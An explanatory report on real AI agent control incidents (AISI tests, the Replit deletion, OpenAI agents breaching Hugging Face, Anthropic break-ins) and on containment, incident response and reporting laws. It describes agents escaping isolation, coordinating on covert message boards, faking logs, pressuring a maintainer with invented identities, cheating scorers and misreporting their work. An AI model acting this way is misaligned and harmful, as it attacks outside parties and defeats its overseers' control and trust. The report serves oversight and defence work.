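In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

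The conditions were unusual:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity.
- The challenge was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task.
- AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet.

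The faulty prompts only partly explain the unsanctioned actions, because agents also took them in some runs where they had the right instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that cyber tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles.

Overall, 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, the true rate under these conditions could be between about 4% and 15%. The real uncertainty is greater, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe, because 44 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7% (by the 3/*n* rule).

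The 8% figure comes from tests that gave agents difficult hacking challenges with their safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how often agents do something similar in ordinary tasks, such as booking a train ticket. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But even a low rate could matter because agents do so many tasks. If the rate in ordinary use were 10,000 times lower, and people gave agents ten million tasks a day (an invented figure), there would still be about 80 cases a day.

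Anthropic reviewed the records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity tests, most of which it had meant to run without internet access, and at first found three break-ins. At AISI's rate, about 11,600 of those runs would have included unsanctioned actions. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counted only serious incidents, while AISI counted every action outside the task. Still, one would expect a gap this large if cutting off internet access prevents most such harm.

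### Limits that do not depend on the agent

Engineers already use most of the following measures to protect systems from human error and faulty software. Each addresses a different failure.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent uses access that its task never required | Someone has to work out what each task needs, and the agent gets stuck if they leave something out |
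| Separate test and live environments | An agent damages real data during development or practice | The test copy may lack the oddities of the live system |
| Restricted network access | An agent reaches websites or people outside its task | The agent can't use sources that nobody thought to allow |
| Human approval | An agent is about to do something irreversible | Work slows down, and people may approve without looking |
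| Backups | An agent has deleted or corrupted data | They lose recent changes and can't recall messages |
| Logs the agent can't alter | An agent's account of its own work is wrong | Logs may hold private data, and someone has to read them |
| A stop mechanism | An agent continues after someone notices a problem | Stopping halfway can leave work in a broken state |

Least privilege would have prevented the Replit deletion if Lemkin's freeze had automatically removed the agent's permission to change the live database. It is less useful when an agent needs broad access to do its job. The agent in the Georgia case had a good reason to use the state's public data, so blocking the whole website would have also blocked legitimate work. It needed a narrower limit, such as permission to read free pages but not to request access to paid ones.

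Separate environments work only if the agent can't move from one to the other. Anthropic had provided a practice form, but its agents could still reach the real website. A filter that let agents read web pages but not submit forms would probably have stopped both the visa applications and the police tip. It would also have blocked many searches and logins, and it would not prevent every change to a website's records, because some sites change them in response to an ordinary page request.

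AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its hacking tests. It will also require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

Backups saved Lemkin's data. They help after an agent's mistake only if they are stored where the agent has no permission to delete them. Their frequency also matters, because with one backup a day, a deletion destroys an average of 12 hours of changes. Backups cannot undo a false police tip, which is a reason to put stricter limits on actions that affect outsiders than on changes to a company's own files.

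Logs are needed because an agent's report of what it did may be wrong, as it was at Replit. In the AISI test, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI could still tell what had happened from its own records of the runs. An agent's explanation of its motives is even less reliable. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but a model can produce a plausible excuse without access to the real cause of its behaviour.

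A stop mechanism should work from outside the agent, by ending its program and cancelling its passwords. Typing commands to the agent may not be enough, as Summer Yue reportedly found. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its first alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun three days earlier. Its general security monitoring had noticed unusual data leaving a test system, but nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI is therefore introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

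An agent that stops suddenly can also cause harm. For example, if it stops while moving customer records between databases, it may leave both incomplete. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the databases save a group of changes only when all are finished.

### When to ask a person

Human approval is the most flexible of these measures because a person can judge a situation that no rule anticipated. It is also the easiest to overuse. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is, *H* the cost of the harm, and *w* the cost of the review. Asking is worthwhile if

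*p* × *c* × *H* > *w*

Suppose it costs $1 of someone's time to review an agent's action before it is carried out, and reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions. If mistakenly deleting a database would cost $50,000, review is worthwhile when the chance that the deletion is a mistake is above 1 in 40,000. For an edit that costs $5 to undo, the chance must be above 1 in 4. Requiring approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are irreversible or expensive to reverse.

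Asking people to approve too many of an agent's actions makes each review worse, because people who have approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Suppose an agent performs 300 actions in a task, five of them irreversible, and each review takes 20 seconds. Reviewing every action takes 100 minutes, which may be longer than doing the task by hand, while reviewing only the irreversible ones takes less than two. If the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes when asked five times but only 30% when asked 300 times, reviewing every action also lets through seven times as many irreversible mistakes.

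The software still has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it fails to flag 5% of them, the share of dangerous mistakes that get through in the shorter process rises from 10% to 14.5%, which is still far below 70%. These numbers are invented, and a company should measure its own by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly wrong request and seeing whether reviewers reject it.

Reviewers also need the right information. Someone who sees only "clean up old data" may approve a deletion they would have rejected if they had seen the name of the live database and the number of records in it. The software should take these details from the command itself, because the agent's summary may be wrong. Reviewers must be willing to refuse, too. Many of those in the British visa case deferred to faulty software. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code in the AISI case was better placed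 to refuse, with no deadline to meet for the agent and no reason to trust a stranger.

### How tight the limits should be

Strict limits can remove much of the reason for using an agent. An agent that can't open web pages is of little use for research, and if it can only plan, someone else has to do the work. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access in its tests was sensible after what had happened, but it makes it harder to learn how its models behave on real websites, where customers will use them. AISI wants to keep its tests realistic for the same reason, and hopes finer network controls will allow this.

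A reasonable approach is to start an agent with narrow permissions and widen them as it builds a good record on similar tasks. An agent that has sorted 10,000 emails correctly might get permission to archive emails, which is easy to reverse, well before permission to delete them. The record has to come from the same version of the model, since an update can change how it behaves.

Agents still need limits as they improve, though people will be tempted to relax them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes that model as both the best aligned the company had released and the one that posed the greatest alignment risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, it may use methods that are harder to follow, and people tend to supervise it less. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models,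 and it says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable.

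## What should a developer do after an incident?

When an agent exceeds its limits, the developer has to stop it, find out what it did, repair the cause and decide when to start again. OpenAI went through these steps twice in July 2026. The first time, it restarted its tests after two days, and within a week its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

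### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The company had switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report of 26 August. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet.

Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated what happened next with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message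 board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never took part. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had several warnings before the breach:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
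- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
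- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories and some internal data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

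OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, when agents were attacking the company's own research systems. The following day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. It announced this on 21 July.

OpenAI contained the problem in stages. On 20 July, it stopped ExploitGym, removed accounts that agents had created and cut back internet access for research. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had missed.

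On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also stopped deployment-focused training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

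### Why the first repair failed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the software service but did not address why agents had attacked it. ExploitGym still contained impossible tasks. OpenAI also kept using a persistent model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. Agents running on that model then found a new way to build a message board.

Responders had found the first message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of it or its significance when they dealt with the crash. They apparently saw a compromised service, a familiar security problem, and not a group of agents working together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

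OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The teams it calls should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders who were uncertain on 27 June would probably have stopped the test, two weeks before the breach. The rule will also interrupt some harmless experiments, but an interruption usually does far less harm than a break-in.

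To make research tasks easier to stop, OpenAI built a central system called Control Room. Each task has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model needs approval from Control Room before it generates an answer. When someone stops a task, Control Room blocks further requests. The Insider reports that this takes at most 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests from the most advanced research models are blocked until it recovers. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system, which should help it avoid missing one as it did in July.

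The time people take to decide whether to stop an agent now matters more than the time it takes to stop it. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 logged events from one weekend, or roughly 300 an hour if the attack lasted 60 hours. At that pace, agents would take about three more actions in the 35 seconds needed to stop them, but about 300 if OpenAI took the full hour it allows for notification and a decision. OpenAI is therefore also working on software that ends a test automatically when the people it calls do not respond.

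OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it isn't very strong evidence because the company now knows what to look for. The September incident was a better test because it was new, and the company says a monitor detected it. The network restrictions still had a gap, but this time OpenAI learned of the attack without a victim having to report it first.

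### How an explanation changes the repair

In a root-cause analysis, investigators look for the conditions that made an incident possible. For each condition, they ask whether the incident would still have happened without it, and whether removing it would prevent similar incidents elsewhere. An incident usually has more than one cause, and the first one found is often the easiest to fix.

For example, on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three break-ins involving Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. In one, a harmful software package reached a security company and 14 other systems.

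Anthropic's first account stressed a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Because of it, the machines were connected to the internet and the instructions were false. A September report also identified recklessness and biased reasoning in the models themselves, which led them to explain away evidence that the internet was real.

Each explanation calls for a different repair, and each repair leaves something unsolved.

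| Explanation | Repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines were online | Block the network and check the block before every test | Agents that need the internet for their work could still attack someone |
| The instructions were false | Correct them, and have agents stop when the facts contradict them | An agent might not accept that the facts contradict them |
| The model explained away evidence | Train and test it on situations with conflicting evidence | It might recognise a real target and attack anyway |
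| The model was reckless | Stop rewarding success achieved by harmful means | It might harm someone by mistake |

The test records supported the wider explanation because they contained signs that the targets were real, and only one model stopped because of those signs. An open network therefore made the attacks possible but not inevitable. The cases Anthropic disclosed in October strengthen this conclusion, because its agents obtained Georgia's vote data during ordinary work, when nobody had told them that the internet was a simulation.

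Suppose, using invented numbers, that one test in 1,000 is accidentally online and that the model attacks a real target in one in ten of those tests. That makes one attack in 10,000 tests. Making either fault ten times rarer reduces the rate to one in 100,000, and doing both reduces it to one in a million. But a customer's agent may be online all the time because its job requires it. Making the model less reckless might help that customer, but checking the test network would not.

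Anthropic was right to revise its account, because early explanations are often incomplete. OpenAI also updated its public statements as its investigation continued. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that organisations should not change such claims silently, because a dated correction records what they knew and why they changed their minds. Developers should still avoid presenting the first cause they find as the whole explanation.

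The Hugging Face breach also had causes outside the network. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as one that some model had solved. The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. METR relays an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. If that is right, models must have passed about 70 or more of these tasks in some other way.

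OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received a reward. Such cheating became more common during the training that led to the research model, as did attempts to explore systems outside the task.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce passing answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got them. If OpenAI is right, hiding the solutions would remove much of their reason to attack. If METR is right, agents might still attack other systems to learn about the scorer, so OpenAI should also remove the impossible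 tasks and reward agents for reporting that a task is broken.

Neither explanation involves a wish to damage Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told readers that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The lack of intent helps explain the cause, but it made little difference to the work Hugging Face had to do afterwards.

### The ten practices of October 2026

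On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on such incidents. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that use such agents. Its title uses "super intelligence", the US administration's official term for AI.

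NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) groups ten practices into five stages. The steps below also draw on a summary in the National Law Review and on The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | Practice | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need; limit communication between them; build a fast way to stop them |
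| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff | Define levels of severity; run drills; let outsiders report problems; have senior leaders accept the risk before a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, its software, the machines and the network; place canaries, which are traps that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Detect | 4. Reliable monitors | Try to defeat the monitors in tests; keep agents away from monitors and logs |
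| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model, its environment and its records; have people verify important facts |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically; pause similar ones; cancel exposed credentials |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuild from clean versions; check that the new controls would have caught the incident; record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agents misused, and share timelines with their responders |
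| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal duties; voluntarily report control incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

In Practice 7, the agencies also advise training-safe recovery, which means recovering from an incident without reinforcing the original behaviour or making later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, if a monitor flags an agent for cheating during training and the developer penalises every flagged example, the model might learn to stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

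### What counts as a control incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies, controls or measures must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, and they may be implicit. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

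An event can be a control incident even if it causes no harm and affects no one outside the company. By this definition, OpenAI had one by 26 May, when agents reached the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the breach. An earlier attempt on 8 May failed, which probably makes it a near miss. Under the OECD's definition, neither would be an incident unless it led to harm. The agencies' broader definition is better for prevention because a developer can learn from an event before anyone is harmed. But the agencies do not define "significant" precisely, and they leave a common severity score to future work.

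"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. They exclude a model with a planted backdoor for the same reason.

This exclusion separates two problems that need different fixes. When an agent obeys an attacker, the developer needs to protect it from untrusted text, but when it breaks its limits without an attacker, the developer has to examine its training, task and permissions. Counting the two together would also hide whether agents were becoming more or less likely to exceed their tasks on their own.

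Responders may not know in the first hours of an incident whether an attacker was involved. They should stop the agent and preserve the evidence in either case, and classify the event later.

Incidents involving groups of agents are even harder to classify. METR notes that agents on the message board received requests from other agents, which they may have taken for instructions. The breach still fits the definition because no operator or outside attacker had told the first agents to organise it. A breach would be harder to classify if an attacker joined such a board and influenced agents that were already misbehaving.

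### Which practices would have helped?

OpenAI would have gained most from the practices on shutdown and recovery. A clear severity level for agents that communicate outside approved channels could have led the company to stop ExploitGym on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Stricter recovery rules could have prevented the restart on 7 July.

However, the agencies suggest replaying what the agent did to check that the new controls catch it, and this step would probably have failed. Agents regained internet access through a different weakness, so replaying the first attack might have shown the repaired service working perfectly. Rebuilding from a clean version of the model would have been more useful, provided that version had not trained with the message board. Searching for similar agents could also have shown how widespread the behaviour was.

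Better preparation would have helped too, though it is hard to say how much. Running separate software services for each test could have prevented the agents from sharing messages. But OpenAI had already tried to isolate the agents from the internet, and they got out by finding weaknesses that nobody knew about. This supports the agencies' advice to assume that agents will often find such weaknesses.

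The reporting practices would hardly have helped Hugging Face during the attack, because OpenAI could not warn a victim it had not identified. A reporting channel at OpenAI would have helped only if Hugging Face had thought to use it, and at first Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible. It could have sent its evidence to every large developer, but that would have meant sharing sensitive details with companies that were not involved in the breach.

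The first practice would have helped Anthropic most. If the network had blocked everything except a short list of approved addresses, the misunderstanding with its testing partner would have been much less dangerous. The agencies also tell developers to give agents clear limits, but clear instructions would not have been enough, because the instructions in these tests were false. Canaries or live monitoring might have detected the attacks as they happened. Anthropic instead found the breaches by reviewing old records of tests that went back to April.

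Anthropic already followed part of the practice on evidence by keeping the records of its tests. It could therefore search them for other cases and later revise its explanation, which it could not have done with only the final scores.

### Criticisms of the practices

The most obvious weakness is that the practices are voluntary, so a company under pressure to release a model can ignore them. Still, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. No court has yet adopted the practices as a standard of care.

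A second criticism is that the guidance is for developers, although many people who have to deal with an incident work elsewhere. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The article recommends that these organisations give every agent its own limited, short-lived credentials and keep independent logs of what it does in their systems. These suggestions are sensible for organisations that know an agent is working for them, but less useful against an uninvited agent that uses a stolen password.

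The guidance gives outsiders some help by telling developers to accept their reports, notify them and share evidence. But a victim also needs to investigate before anyone notifies it. When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in its logs from leaving the company. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted cyber defenders. Organisations that might need such help should arrange it before an attack.

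The TechRadar article also calls the definition of a control incident too narrow because it leaves out prompt injection. This criticism is only partly fair, since the exclusion helps to identify causes and existing security guidance covers attacks. The definition has a bigger gap for anyone concerned with unintended harm in general. A chatbot that encourages a delusion may not break any limit its operator set, so the case would not count as a control incident even if the user was badly harmed.

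NIST plans to address some of these gaps. The work began in July 2025, when the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the government to include AI in its existing incident-response guidance, as Raunak and Cihon noted at a NIST workshop in May (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an industry task group on agents then commented on the ten practices.

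NIST now plans to update its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would deal with cybersecurity incidents involving AI, while a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The second part could include the chatbot cases, but NIST has not committed to writing it. The agency also plans to work on logging and evidence sharing, and to create a group where organisations can exchange lessons from incidents.

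### Who should investigate?

A developer has to begin the investigation itself because it has the records and can stop its agents. But it has reasons to prefer explanations that imply an easy fix or do not embarrass its leaders. METR proposes that developers log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do this work, or at least review it.

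METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows the value and limits of this approach. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent records, including the agents' reasoning, and let them speak to nine researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators learned things that OpenAI explained less fully in its report, such as how agents coordinated their work and why so many joined an attack they recognised as outside their task.

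METR also improved its findings by asking for more data. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records, chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a broader set, which led METR to revise its report significantly. For example, METR had thought a certain name referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

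However, OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on only seven questions with METR. The inquiry did not cover:

- the earlier incidents in training and how the behaviour arose;
- the later attack on OpenAI's own systems;
- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked;
- whether its planned repairs were adequate.

The omitted material includes much of what a root-cause analysis needs. METR could say a lot about what agents did after 7 July, but it could not judge the decision to restart the tests that day. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report was outside its remit. The METR report is therefore not independent confirmation of OpenAI's account.

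OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR also says it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but an investigator who depends on companies' invitations will always have this problem.

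Time was another limit, because three people spent only six days at OpenAI. Reading for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each record, and many records were millions of words or word fragments long. They therefore relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the data. Those agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data in an early chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The practices published in October recommend checking important facts with people and with models from a different family, which would reduce the risk of such errors.

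After a serious incident, an outside investigator should be able to choose which dates to examine, follow the evidence into training and management decisions, and publish conclusions the company dislikes. The company could still protect trade secrets, personal data and unrepaired weaknesses, but the investigator should state what was removed and whether it mattered. Developers should agree to these terms before an incident happens. OpenAI and METR did not reach their agreement until 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the breach. By then OpenAI had shut down the research model, so METR could not test it.

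## Who must be told about an incident, and how soon?

An investigation can protect other companies and the public only if they hear about the incident. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents to a government office. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days, but the definitions of an incident matter more. OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, while California officials said their state's law did not require a report.

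### Four sets of rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The laws' texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Both laws apply to "frontier developers", defined as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

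The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. One, in Article 55, applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The deadlines for this duty are in the safety chapter of a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies can also show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

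Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. The EU has postponed its rules for these systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Article 73 should have little effect before those dates.

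| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and the Code | EU: Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | The same | A "serious incident"; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | A "serious incident" |
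| First report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days after becoming aware, depending on the harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office | National market surveillance authorities |
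| Publicity | Reports are secret; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Reports are secret; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No general duty to publish | No general duty to publish |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

Laws in California and New York require every frontier developer to report incidents, but their penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

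The two states ask for little in a first report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code must report much more: the chain of events, the harm, the people affected, the corrective actions and a root-cause analysis. They must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

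### The Hugging Face breach under each law

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of the definitions exclude the breach because they require harm of a certain size or type.

| Kind of incident | Words that decide the matter | The breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury |
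| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below this scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | "materially increased catastrophic risk", and not in a test "designed to elicit this behavior" | Arguable |

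The fourth category comes closest to applying. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

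The harder question is whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to pass a test did not make a disaster with 50 deaths more likely. One could also argue that the agents did make such a disaster more likely, because they were able to organise an attack and get past their developer's controls. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", but Mission Local does not quote his reasons. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, which he could do without a report because the breach was already public.

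New York has adopted California's definition, so a similar breach in 2027 would probably be treated the same way there. The new office can write rules on additional reporting, so New York has some room to require more without a new law.

The EU's definition has a lower bar for harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote it in full. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to:

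- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The first two do not fit the breach, and it is doubtful that the others do. The Code is clearer. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. What happened at Hugging Face fits that description, whether or not anyone was hurt. Article 73 would not apply, because a hacking test is not one of the high-risk uses.

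OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. However, OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to do so. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The EU also could not enforce such duties until 2 August, three weeks after the breach.

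The definitions produce an even larger difference for chatbots. If a chatbot contributed to one user's suicide, California's law would probably not require a report, because its definitions of loss of control and catastrophe don't cover a harmful conversation or a single death. In the EU, a company that reasonably suspected its model had indirectly led to the death would probably have to report it. The American laws were written for disasters, so they do not cover most of the harm that AI systems have caused so far.

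Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the reporting duty by limiting some categories of incident to actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The law's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which includes the theft of model weights that leads only to property damage. An employee could therefore have legal protection for disclosing an event that the company has no duty to report.

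### Why the threshold matters more than the deadline

OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. If the event had qualified under all three sets of rules, the first report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU's Code and 4 August in California. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before any of these dates.

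A duty to report near misses could have changed more. OpenAI's staff noticed around 26 May that agents had forbidden internet access. A report would have been due by 29 May under a 72-hour rule and by 10 June under a 15-day rule, at least a month before the breach. An official might then have asked what the company had done to stop agents getting such access again. But the report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and followed up. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, rightly warns that reporting rules do not replace the ability to respond.

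The Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. This is a good reason not to demand a root cause within 72 hours, but a weak objection to requiring a brief first notice by then, since a company can state what it knows and what it is still checking. Both states let a developer amend its report later, and the EU's Code spreads the work over several reports.

### Time to detect and time to notify

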